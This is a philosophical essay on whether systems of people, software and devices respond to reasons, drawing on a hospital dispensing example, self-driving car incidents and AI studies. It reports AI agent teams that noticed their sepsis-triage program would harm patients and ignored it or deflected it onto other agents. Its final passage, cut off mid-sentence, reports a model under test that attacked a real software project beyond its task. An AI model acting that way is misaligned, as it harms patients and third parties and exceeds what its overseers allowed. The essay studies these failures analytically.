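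*Responsibility and Control* explains the difference by separating the power to recognise reasons from the power to act on them. In a passage quoted in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, an article on autism, Fischer and Ravizza say that a pattern of recognition makes it plausible that an agent has the "cognitive power" to recognise the incentive actually present. A single reaction is meant to make it plausible that the agent also has the "executive power" to act on it. A shoplifter's understanding of fines is little evidence that they understand why other people's property matters. But if reactivity is all of a piece, so that an agent who can act on one recognised reason can act on any other, the shoplifter's reaction to a fine is evidence that they can act on the moral reason too.

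Counting reactions to non-moral reasons also avoids excusing people for moral indifference. If reactivity required a reaction to a moral reason, someone who recognised moral reasons but never acted on them would not be responsible for anything, even if they responded readily to money or the threat of prison.

*Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) disputes the idea of a single executive power. It argues that psychopathy points to at least two systems for recognising reasons, and that reactivity then also divides into at least two. If so, a person may react to a fine without using the ability needed to act on a moral reason.

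A hospital can easily have the same mixture of moral recognition and non-moral reaction. The pharmacist may know that amoxicillin can kill an allergic patient and approve the order anyway, but place a hold whenever the doctor has left out a billing code. A missing code is a sufficient reason to delay a routine order if the doctor can supply it in a minute. The reason is administrative rather than moral, but under Fischer and Ravizza's rule, reacting to it could still show that the system is weakly reactive.

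### Four versions of Monday's order

Whether the release came from a weakly reactive system can depend on what "sufficient reason" means. The table applies four readings of the term to four hypothetical versions of Monday's order, which differ only in what would have led the pharmacist to place a hold. A "good reason" here is a fact that justifies withholding the drug.

| The pharmacist would have placed a hold only… | Any motive | Any good reason | A good reason that is not overwhelming | A moral reason that is not overwhelming |
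|---|---|---|---|---|
| to pass the order to the night shift | Yes | No | No | No |
| because a billing code was missing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| because the building was on fire | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| because of the allergy, on an evening with a short queue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If any motive counts as a sufficient reason, the condition is far too easy to meet, since even a pharmacist who is dodging work passes. Counting any good reason is closest to Fischer and Ravizza's wording, and it excludes the pharmacist who is dodging work but still counts the fire. Requiring a reaction to every good reason would make the condition too hard to meet, and all four versions would fail it, as the book thief failed Fischer's strong test.

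The two readings that exclude overwhelming reasons differ only on whether a missing billing code counts as a sufficient reason. Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of non-moral reasons supports counting it. That is defensible for a single person if the same power to act serves every reason the person recognises. In the hospital, however, a missing billing code might flash on the approval screen, while the allergy appears on a page that the pharmacist has to open. A hold for the missing code would then show that the button and the cabinet work, but not that an allergy could ever have led anyone to press the button.

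## Whether one reaction shows a capacity to react to other reasons

Fischer and Ravizza can accept a single reaction as proof of a general capacity only because they hold that reactivity is all of a piece, meaning that whatever can react to one reason can react to any. This is plausible for one person, since the same person weighs every reason and acts on the result. A system of people, software and devices has no single place where this happens unless somebody has built one. A reason may sit in a database, on a nurse's notepad or in a manager's inbox, and it can affect the outcome only if something connects that place to a part that can change what happens.

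### A separate route for each reason

In the dispensing system, that part is the cabinet. Suppose three things could make it dangerous to release a drug. The patient may be allergic to it. The doctor may have entered the order under the wrong patient's name, which a nurse on the ward would notice. Or the manufacturer may have recalled the batch, which the purchasing office records in the hospital's stock database.

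| Reason to withhold the drug | What registers it | Is there a route to the cabinet? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is allergic to it | The patient's record | Yes. The pharmacist can open the allergy page and place a hold. |
| The order names the wrong patient | A nurse on the ward | Not in time. The nurse can only file an error report, which the pharmacy reads the next morning. |
| The manufacturer has recalled the batch | The stock database | No. Neither the pharmacist nor the cabinet receives any information from the database. |

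Tuesday's hold shows that the route for allergies, the button and the lock all work. The pharmacist would also need the button and the lock to stop a recalled batch, but the hold is no evidence that news of a recall could reach the pharmacist. More holds for allergies would show how reliable the allergy route is, but would not test whether the system can react to a recall.

A route also has to be fast enough. The nurse's report reaches someone with a hold button, but only after the cabinet has released the drug.

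Fischer and Ravizza, in their reply to Mele, compare an addict with an irresistible urge to a sailor whose rudder has broken. Both are passive, because nothing they do will change where they are going. Fischer and Ravizza treat this passivity in a person as a general condition of the mechanism. But a hospital can be unable to respond to recalled batches and still respond perfectly well to allergies.

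A defender of their claim could answer that the hospital has not *recognised* the recall until the news reaches someone who can act on it. The missing route would then be a failure of receptivity, and reactivity would begin at the pharmacist's desk, where the pharmacist presses the same button whatever the reason. This keeps the claim true, but only of the pharmacist and the equipment beyond the desk. The hospital could still have withheld the recalled batch only if the news could have reached the desk, and Tuesday's hold would still be no evidence that it could.

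### Tony and the actual reason

Todd and Tognazzini imagine a character, Tony, who can recognize anyone's pain as a reason except yours. The hospital is in a similar position if it can take account of every danger except a recalled batch.

Todd and Tognazzini argue against the reply that Tony fails the existing test of regular receptivity because his pattern of recognition is too odd to count as understandable. If he failed for that reason, they argue, he would fail whenever he acted from the same mechanism, and so would not be responsible even for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason. Similarly, if the hospital system's inability to recognise recalls made the whole system unreceptive, it would also fail the test on Monday, when the only danger was an allergy plainly listed in the record.

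They also consider a middle position, on which receptivity is "part of a piece", meaning that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. This is attractive in ordinary cases. If a friend admits that having made a promise to Jim was a reason to keep it, but claims not to see why the same was true of a promise to Jill, the natural response is to disbelieve the friend. But Randolph Clarke pointed out to them that one can rebuild the counterexample with a version of Tony who is blind to every reason based on pain and sees all the others.

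The middle position is more useful for a system, because the routes that information takes through the system show which reasons belong together. Penicillin allergies on two patients' records reach the cabinet in the same way, so Tuesday's hold is good evidence about Monday's order. If a patient mentions an allergy to a nurse who doesn't write it down, the danger is of the same type, but the information has no route to the cabinet. Sorting reasons by subject would group this allergy with the recorded ones, and Tuesday's hold would wrongly seem to be evidence about it too.

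Todd and Tognazzini prefer to require receptivity to the actual reason, because the existing conditions test whether a mechanism works properly in the abstract, without connecting it to the circumstances in which the person acted.

They use the claim that reactivity is all of a piece to avoid a matching requirement for reactivity, but they also note that Fischer later argued that the theory's fundamentals could survive without that claim. Without it, the gap reopens, this time in reactivity rather than receptivity. A different Tony might recognize that your pain is a reason not to slap you, but have a mechanism that could never lead him to refrain for that reason, although it could for anyone else's pain. This Tony seems no more responsible for slapping you than the original one.

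A matching requirement for human-machine systems, adapted from theirs, would keep the clauses of the provisional restatement but make one stricter. The sufficient reason in the imagined scenario would have to be the one present on the actual occasion. A system that met this requirement would be reactive to the actual reason.

Adding this requirement is safe whichever side is right about reactivity. If reactivity is all of a piece, every weakly reactive mechanism that can recognise the actual reason already meets the requirement. If it is not, the requirement excludes cases that the original condition wrongly lets in. The requirement is still weak, and it does not excuse the book thief for being stubborn. He meets it if there is even one situation in which he would leave the book on the shelf because stealing is wrong.

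Monday's release passes because the pharmacist could have opened the page and placed a hold for the allergy. If the cabinet had released a recalled batch that same evening, that release would fail, even though the same arrangement had withheld a drug for good reason in other circumstances.

The hospital whose pharmacists place holds only during a fire is a harder case. An allergy plainly has a route to a hold, since the warning appears on the pharmacist's screen next to a working hold button. But it is unclear whether people who never act on the warning are able to, which is the old question about Fred and the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza may be right that a pharmacist who can press the button for a fire can press it for an allergy, but their claim could be true of every person in a system and still be false of the system as a whole.

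### Companies that do not act on their own judgements

An organisation may fail to do what it has good reason to do because it lacks a route, or because it has one and doesn't use it. Aristotle compared a weak-willed person to a city that passes good laws and doesn't apply them. Silver (2024) argues in *Corporate Weakness of Will* that companies can literally be weak-willed.

Silver's main example is an invented furniture company, Chairs 4 All, whose mission statement makes diversity in hiring and promotion one of its highest priorities. Seven years later, an audit finds the company less diverse than 90% of firms of its size or in its sector, with no improvement on any measure. Biased managers may be partly to blame, but Silver thinks the company has failed too, because it made the right judgement about what to do and did not enforce it.

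The philosopher Peter French argued that companies are less prone to such weakness than people, because their designers can build rules and procedures that override it. Silver asks whether anyone has built companies that way. In his simplified version of the Volkswagen scandal, a carmaker adopts a policy of meeting legal standards, then cheats on the tests because cheating is easier than complying cheaply. The company's many rules are no more effective at restraining it than a person's good resolutions would be.

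He thinks companies most often go wrong through something like habit. Executives settle on a new policy, while everyone else keeps following established routines that the policy has never disturbed. Those employees are still acting for the reasons that led the company to set up the routines. This differs from a case Pettit had described, in which members of a group knowingly defy its decision because they disagree with it, perhaps for admirable motives.

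Habits of this kind are confined to particular parts of an organisation. Chairs 4 All might change its prices within a week of a rise in timber costs, because the people who track costs report to the people who set prices. The same company might go seven years without any change in hiring. Its quick reaction to timber costs would show that it can act on some of its judgements, but not that a judgement about diversity could reach the managers who read job applications.

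Silver separates weakness from compulsion by asking how far the company could have controlled the conduct. If one firm instruction from the executives would have changed how managers hired, the company had a means of control and neglected it, which is weakness. If no instruction could have changed this, its conduct is closer to compulsion. Silver also counts it as a kind of weakness when one part of an organisation does not know what another is doing but *should*. That is a fair criticism of whoever left the two parts unconnected, but the fact that a company should have connected them doesn't show that it was able to react without the connection.

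### A common stop authority

Defenders of the one-scenario standard can reasonably reply that designers can give a system something close to a person's single ability to act. Suppose the hospital installs a stop control that immediately shuts the cabinet until someone has looked into the problem. The pharmacist, the nurses, the purchasing office and the software can all trigger it for any reason. Each of the three dangers in the table can now lead to a shutdown. Seeing the control work once, even for a fire, gives evidence about the part of the path that all the reasons share.

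This restores much of the unity that the claim about reactivity requires. It also suggests a practical test, in which an engineer checks the shared control thoroughly and then checks each connection to it. But the connections still matter. A nurse can press a button, whereas a database does nothing about a recalled batch unless someone programs it to compare the recall with the cabinet's stock and send a signal. If the purchasing office never sets this up, the recall remains disconnected from the shared control.

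A stop control also helps only with reasons to stop. If a patient goes into shock and needs adrenaline, but the software has wrongly blocked the order, there is sufficient reason for the cabinet to open, and a stop control cannot open it. A person can respond to a reason by doing more, doing less or doing something else, and a system would need a shared control over all of these to respond as widely.

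Even when stopping is the right response, someone has to know there is a reason to stop, see it as their job to act, and keep the system stopped for as long as the reason lasts. Each of these has gone wrong in a real or experimental system.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, outside a crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to establish their causes, not to assign blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's data and video to reconstruct the final seconds.

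| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software changed its classification repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". |
| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision and began a one-second suppression of braking. |
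| About 1 | The operator looked up. |
| 0.2 | The suppression ended. The car sounded an alert and the software started a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel. |

For about the first four seconds, the failure was mainly one of recognition. The software discarded an object's past movements each time it reclassified the object, so it kept treating the woman as something new and did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing outside crosswalks.

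By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had registered a sufficient reason to brake, so the failure from then on was one of reactivity. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. At more than 40 mph, the car covered about 60 feet in that second.

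In an emergency, the software would brake as hard as its settings allowed if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe. A test in which the car stopped in time to avoid a collision would therefore have proved that the software was weakly reactive. But it would have given the wrong idea of what the software would do for the woman in Tempe, even though the reason to brake was of the same type.

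The Volvo's own emergency braking system could brake for pedestrians when a person was driving, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way of ranking conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

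The operator came closest to being a common stop authority. She could brake or steer for any reason, and Uber relied on her as its main safeguard. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the woman, or at least to reduce the force of the impact, if she had been watching the road. The car and operator together could therefore react to the actual reason. But this ability depended on her watching the road, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down.

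An event earlier in the drive shows how little one reaction can prove. About 19 minutes before the crash, the automated system sounded an alert because it was about to disengage, and the operator took control three seconds later. Her reaction was good evidence that an alert could get her to take the wheel, but no evidence that the software would alert her to a pedestrian in time. When the crash came, the software gave her only a fifth of a second of warning.

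The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Giving someone the power to stop a system does not make the system react dependably if nobody makes sure that this person is paying attention.

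### Teams of AI agents

An experiment with software agents separates discovering a problem from trying to fix it more clearly than an accident can. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, all running on the same language model. No people took part, so the teams were not human-machine systems, but they divided work in the same way. A manager agent split each project into eight pieces and gave one to each of eight coding agents. The coders shared a workspace and could edit files, but they could not message one another.

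In one project, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They received 400 invented patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95% of the cases and to keep the average cost below about $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only 27 of the 28 cases, the fewest that would meet the first goal, and discharging everyone else would have cost an average of $1,445. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between catching cases and saving money.

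With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the teams' programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often in the runs with the largest gap. Some noticed the harm and ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's problem. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

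They then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explained. Across all five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Controlling for whether anyone had tested the program reduced the gap to 18 points, and adding whether anyone had noticed the harm reduced it to 17. Adding whether anyone had tried to fix the harm reduced it to 4, which could not be distinguished from chance. Most of the reduction came at this last step, which suggests that the teams' main weakness was in reacting to the harm rather than in noticing it. However, the evidence is correlational, and adding the behaviours in a different order could have changed how much each appeared to explain. In a second project, a program for recommending news articles, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

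An agent that would have fixed the program when working alone often left it as it was when the fault lay outside its own assignment. This is awkward for the claim that an agent that can react to one reason can react to others. The coders had the tools to edit the files, so the obstacle was how the manager had divided the work. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assignment is often sensible, since an agent that acts on its own initiative outside its task can do damage. The rule against nurses interfering with approved orders has a similar justification.

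The attempts to close the gap partly test the stop-authority reply. In the sepsis project, the teams did not reliably improve when every coder was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and should fix any problem it saw. They also did not improve when coders had to report concerns to the manager or when agents reviewed each other's work. Making one coder the safety lead, who had to check the whole program and could change any file, helped more. This worked on three of the five models and had uneven results on the other two. Combining the lead with a written statement of the safety requirements brought the teams back to the level of single agents.

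A control that everyone may use can therefore go unused, because each member can assume the problem is somebody else's. For the hospital, this favours assigning one person on each shift to look for reasons to stop the cabinet, as well as giving everyone the button. The study covered only Anthropic's models, and people may respond differently to being told they are all responsible.

### Driverless taxis and school buses

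A system can also react to a reason and then abandon the reaction too soon. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove on. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo had designed the cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. After a software release in August, a car waiting for a bus could calculate that it might be obstructing the bus and set off again.

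The software had registered a sufficient reason to wait and had begun to act on it, but a rule with a different purpose then cancelled the reaction. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November. The Austin school district then reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure that the cars would obey the law.

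According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a question to Waymo's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, all with drivers, also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

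In this case the software could brake in response to the bus, and it did. It could also consult a person with the authority to decide what the car should do next, and that person's mistake undid the software's correct reaction. The November update had fixed the problem with the rule about priority vehicles, but a wrong answer from a remote employee could still cause a car to pass a bus.

It is not yet clear how often this happens. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the update had been adequate, because most of the known incidents came after it. The regulator is also trying to establish what caused those incidents, and many may not have involved remote staff.

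The January incident still exposes a weakness in the idea of a common stop authority. If every part of the hospital can shut the cabinet, somebody must also be able to reopen it, or one false alarm would leave the whole ward without drugs. Whoever has that power can cancel a justified stop as easily as a mistaken one. Suppose a nurse stops an order because it names the wrong patient, and a pharmacist who sees only a correct dose and a clean allergy page lifts the stop. The cabinet responded to the nurse's reason, but the pharmacist lifted the stop without knowing what that reason was. A stop control should therefore show the person who can lift a stop the reason for it.

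## Whether random variation can satisfy the condition

A route lets a reason change what a system does, but a system's behaviour can also change without one, as when a drawer jams, software crashes or a tired person presses the wrong button. Weak reactivity requires only one possible scenario, and random variation can produce scenarios of almost any kind. If a fault keeps the dispensing cabinet shut for one order in fifty, whatever the order is for, then in some possible scenario that order is for amoxicillin and the patient is allergic to it. In that scenario there is sufficient reason to withhold the drug, and the cabinet stays shut. If that were enough, every machine would be weakly reactive, because no machine is perfectly reliable.

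### Accidents and abilities

Fischer and Ravizza's definition excludes such accidents by requiring the agent to do otherwise *for* the sufficient reason, a clause that Todd and Tognazzini call crucial. Like the jammed drawer, the cabinet does not show weak reactivity, since it stays shut because of the fault and not the allergy.

In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer similarly distinguishes an agent's ability to do otherwise from the mere possibility that something different will happen, "perhaps by accident or as a result of some random process". He is addressing a different question, whether responsibility requires alternative possibilities. He thinks it does not, but he argues that people who think it does should not settle for random alternatives, because these could not make an agent responsible.

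Fischer compares two situations. In the first, an agent has no alternative to what he does, and Fischer grants for the sake of argument that the agent is therefore not responsible. The second is the same except that the agent might have blushed involuntarily. The blush is an alternative, but it gives the agent no more control over his conduct, so it can't be what makes him responsible.

The same comparison works for reactivity. If an engineer has disconnected a cabinet's hold button, no reason can lead to a hold. If a wire inside the cabinet then comes loose and the door sometimes fails to open, there is a new possible outcome, but the hospital is no more able than before to act on an allergy.

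R. Jay Wallace and other critics have complained that Fischer declared which alternatives matter without arguing for it. Fischer replies that he has given some argument, and that philosophers must sometimes rely on basic judgements they cannot explain further. Excluding accidents from weak reactivity needs less defence, since a system that behaves differently because of a loose wire is not acting on a reason it has recognised.

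### What connects a reason to an action

When someone refuses an overpriced concert ticket, one mind connects the reason to the action, but in the hospital perhaps nobody has the whole connection in mind. Hess (2018) argues in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* that companies can act out of respect for the moral law even though they are not conscious. If that is right, a hospital can act for a reason without being conscious. But we still have to say what kind of connection between an allergy and a hold would be enough.

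On the simplest reading of the condition, which is based only on probabilities, a system can withhold a drug because of an allergy if the allergy makes withholding it more likely.

Another reading adapts a counterfactual test from Hess's 2014 article, under which employees act because of a company's commitment if they would have acted differently without it. By the adapted test, the cabinet stayed shut because of the allergy if it would have opened for an otherwise identical patient without the allergy.

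A stricter reading requires the allergy to make a hold more likely through the part of the system that registers it, and the hold to depend on what that part registers. The record must make a difference because it lists an allergy to the drug and not, for example, because it is unusually long.

Four hypothetical versions of the dispensing system show where these readings differ. All four have a fault that keeps the cabinet shut for a random 2% of orders. "Held" here means that the drug stays in the cabinet, for whatever reason.

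| System | What can keep the drug in the cabinet | Held if there is no allergy | Held if there is an allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault only | The random fault | 2% | 2% |
| Allergy page | The fault, or a pharmacist who usually reads the allergy page | 2% | 70% |
| Printer jams | The fault, or a label printer that often jams on allergy notes | 2% | 40% |
| Spot checks | The fault, or a pharmacist who checks a random 10% of orders and holds every one that conflicts with an allergy | 2% | 11.8% |

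A single hold by the system with only the fault can mislead an auditor. Of 200 orders for allergic patients, the system would hold about four, and the chance of at least one hold is about 98% (1 − 0.98^200). An auditor who found that hold would see a recorded allergy and a drug that stayed in the cabinet. But the system would hold about as many of 200 orders for patients without allergies. It fails the condition on every reading, because the allergy has no effect on what the fault does.

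The system whose pharmacist usually reads the allergy page satisfies the condition on every interpretation. Some of its holds are still accidents, since the fault may stop an order before the pharmacist has looked at it, but weak reactivity requires only that some possible hold be a response to the allergy.

The printer is where the readings disagree. In this system, the cabinet will not release a drug until its label has printed. If the patient has an allergy of any kind, the printer adds a note to the label, and longer labels often jam. The allergy makes a hold 20 times as likely, so the system passes if only probabilities matter. It also passes the counterfactual test, because without the allergy the label would usually have been short enough to print and the cabinet would have opened. (Hess wrote the test for employees, not printers, so this is an objection only to the adaptation.)

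But the printer jams because of the note's length, not its meaning. It would jam just as often if the patient were allergic to peanuts, which is no reason to withhold amoxicillin, or if the note gave the ward's visiting hours. Philosophers call this kind of accident a deviant causal chain. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and this wish unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His wish causes him to let go, but he does not let go for that reason. The printer system likewise does not react to the allergy, although the allergy often causes the hold.

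The spot checks satisfy the condition even though chance determines which orders the pharmacist examines, because the pharmacist decides whether to hold each one based on the patient's record. Of 1,000 orders for allergic patients, the pharmacist would check 100 and hold all of them. The fault would cause 18 of the other 900 to be held, for a total of 118.

The jamming printer looks much more responsive than the spot checks when judged by hold rates alone. An engineer could tell them apart by sending through test orders that differ only in listing a peanut allergy instead of a penicillin allergy. The printer system would still hold 40% of these orders, while the spot-check system's hold rate would drop to 2%. Distinguishing spot checks from a fault alone takes more than one hold, but 200 test orders with a penicillin allergy should be enough. The spot-check system would hold about 24 of them,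 whereas a system with only the fault would hold 12 or more in fewer than one in a thousand such batches.

The spot checks reveal a second problem with the counterfactual test. In about two of every 1,000 orders for allergic patients, the pharmacist finds the allergy and places a hold on an order that the fault would have stopped anyway. The pharmacist places the hold because of the allergy, but the cabinet would have stayed shut even without the allergy, so the test wrongly implies that the allergy was not the reason for the hold. The route reading gives the right answer because it depends on how the hold came about.

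Whether an order outside the random 10% could have been held depends on whether the result of the draw counts as part of the arrangement. If it does, and Monday's order was outside the 10%, nothing in the record could have stopped it. But it is better to treat the draw like the length of the pharmacist's queue, which varies from order to order while the people, software and rules keep their roles. The release of an unchecked order then comes from a weakly reactive system, although a bad one. The system gives the drug to 88% of the patients the drug could harm, and it would fail any sensible threshold for tracking allergies.

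### Deciding by chance

People sometimes use chance to decide what to do, not just where to look, as in the spot checks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin must accept responsibility for the outcome and cannot blame the coin. The example illustrates ownership, since the person chose a method they knew to be random, but it doesn't show that the method responds to reasons.

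Whether random variation can satisfy the condition depends on when the person would ignore the random result. Suppose two patients have an equally urgent need for the last dose of a drug, and the pharmacist tosses a coin to choose between them. If one of them were allergic, the pharmacist would give the dose to the other without using the coin. The pharmacist's way of deciding is therefore weakly reactive, even though the coin is not. A pharmacist who tossed a coin for every order and always followed the result would not be weakly reactive. That pharmacist would hold half the orders for allergic patients and half of all the others, as the random fault does but more often.

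A harder case is a pharmacist who approves every order unless the record lists a relevant allergy, and then tosses a coin to decide whether to place a hold. With the random fault included, an allergy raises the proportion of held orders from 2% to 51%, because the pharmacist has read the record. On the route reading, the system has reacted to the allergy, even though the pharmacist is reckless to leave the decision to a coin. Ruling out every case where chance comes between seeing a reason and acting on it would be too strict. Even if random events in the brain sometimes stop people from carrying out their intentions, they can still act for reasons when nothing stops them.

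### Rare errors by a reliable system

Chance can also make a responsive system look unresponsive. In *The Fallibility Paradox*, the philosopher Chandra Sripada describes a woman performing a demanding mental task over many trials. She is deeply committed to doing her best and is extremely reliable but, being human, will inevitably make a few errors. Theories like Fischer and Ravizza's seem to imply that she is responsible for those errors, because her way of acting is responsive to reasons on every trial. Sripada finds this hard to accept, since the woman cannot avoid errors altogether.

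The hospital could face the same problem. Suppose a conscientious pharmacist catches 99.5% of allergies and handles 200 orders a year for patients who have one. Even if the pharmacist takes equal care over every order, there is a 63% chance that at least one dangerous order will get through during the year. The system that releases the drug is weakly reactive, but so was the system on Monday, when the pharmacist didn't open the allergy page, so weak reactivity does not distinguish a rare slip from neglect.

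A defender of Fischer and Ravizza could reply that the pharmacist could have caught any particular order, even if nobody could catch them all. This is true in the sense that weak reactivity requires, because there was a working process by which the allergy could lead to a hold. But it does not show that the pharmacist, who had already tried as hard as possible, could have done anything more to prevent the slip. The defender could also say, as Fischer and Ravizza did about Fred, that someone can be responsible without deserving blame. Either way, a single error or a single hold is poor evidence about whether a system can react.

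### An entropy measure that rewards coin tosses

Numerical measures of human involvement are also vulnerable to randomness. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a score for a person's share of causal responsibility for what a system does. They developed it because engineers lacked a quantitative model of human responsibility. The score uses Shannon entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event whose outcome is certain has an entropy of zero. In its simplest form, the score is:

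Responsibility = H(Z given Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action the whole system takes, and Y is the automated part's output. The score is therefore the fraction of the uncertainty about the system's action that remains once the automation's output is known. If the person always follows the automation, no uncertainty remains and the score is 0. The score is 1 if and only if the action is statistically independent of the automation's output. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which applies the measure to an automated dairy, states the same condition for the operator's choice of action.

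An operator who tosses a coin therefore gets the maximum score. Suppose the dispensing software recommends releasing 90% of orders and holding 10%, and the pharmacist makes the final decision. One pharmacist ignores the software, tosses a fair coin for every order, and scores 1. Another follows the software but overrides the 5% of release recommendations and 5% of hold recommendations that the patients' records show to be wrong. This second pharmacist scores only about 0.49, even though the first doesn't respond to reasons at all.

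Douer and Meyer's score measures how far the automation fails to determine the outcome. They did not design it to measure how well a person decides. They apply it to a weapon system whose operator is rational, understands how accurate the automation is, and has independent information about possible targets. On those assumptions, a high score usually means that the operator's own information is influencing the outcome. The coin tosser violates these assumptions, but the formula does not distinguish noise from good human judgement.

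One could repair the measure by scoring how much knowing whether the patient has an allergy reduces the remaining uncertainty. The coin tosser would then score zero, but the jamming printer would still rank above the spot checks, because the repaired measure also depends only on how often things happen together.

### Testing whether a system would adapt

Research on how to recognise agents offers a better test for accidental connections. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons move agents. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A company meets the definition if it would set a different price on learning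 that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start choosing left. The method compares the probabilities of different outcomes before and after a change. A single outcome would reveal little, because the mouse might have slipped, so one lucky slip does not count as a response.

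Kenton and colleagues also check why the behaviour changes, by imagining that a choice no longer has consequences. If the mouse knew that its choice did not affect where it went, it would have no reason to adjust that choice to the position of the cheese. A variable counts as a decision only if it stops responding to such changes when it no longer has any effects.

In the hospital case, this method would change what the drug does rather than which patients are allergic to it. Suppose a manufacturer developed a form of amoxicillin that was harmless to people with penicillin allergies, and the hospital told everyone. The pharmacists who read the allergy page or make spot checks would stop holding orders for it. The printer would still jam, and the fault would still stop 2% of orders. The test therefore gives the same results for the four systems as the route reading does. It also explains why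 the printer fails the condition, since the danger to patients plays no part in keeping it jamming.

The method is stricter about ordinary software. A program that blocks every order conflicting with an allergy would keep blocking the harmless drug until somebody rewrote it. Kenton and colleagues discuss the same problem with a thermostat, which would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room. They conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. Similarly, the blocking program passes if the system includes the committee that asked for it. This plausibly distinguishes the program from the printer, since somebody installed the program because of the danger. If the managers discovered that the jams protected allergic patients and left the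 printer unrepaired for that reason, the printer would start to resemble a crude safety device.

The committee is still too slow to be part of the arrangement that handles each order, but its reasons help explain why a block counts as a response to the allergy. Whether the system can respond in time depends on the program.

The formal results also rely on strong assumptions. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly if, among other things, every agent always chooses the best option open to it, which a tired pharmacist does not do. The procedure also depends on a distinction between ordinary variables and "mechanism" variables, which set the rules that ordinary variables follow. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can describe essentially the same system with or without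 mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent in one description but not in the other. The paper also calls the procedure theoretical rather than practical. For a hospital, the useful part is asking what would change if the danger disappeared, which staff can often answer without running the full procedure.

### Adding a reason to stop

Researchers made a similar comparison in practice when they investigated an AI model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model began attacking a real software project unrelated to the test. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so researchers asked whether evidence that these people were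 real would have stopped it.

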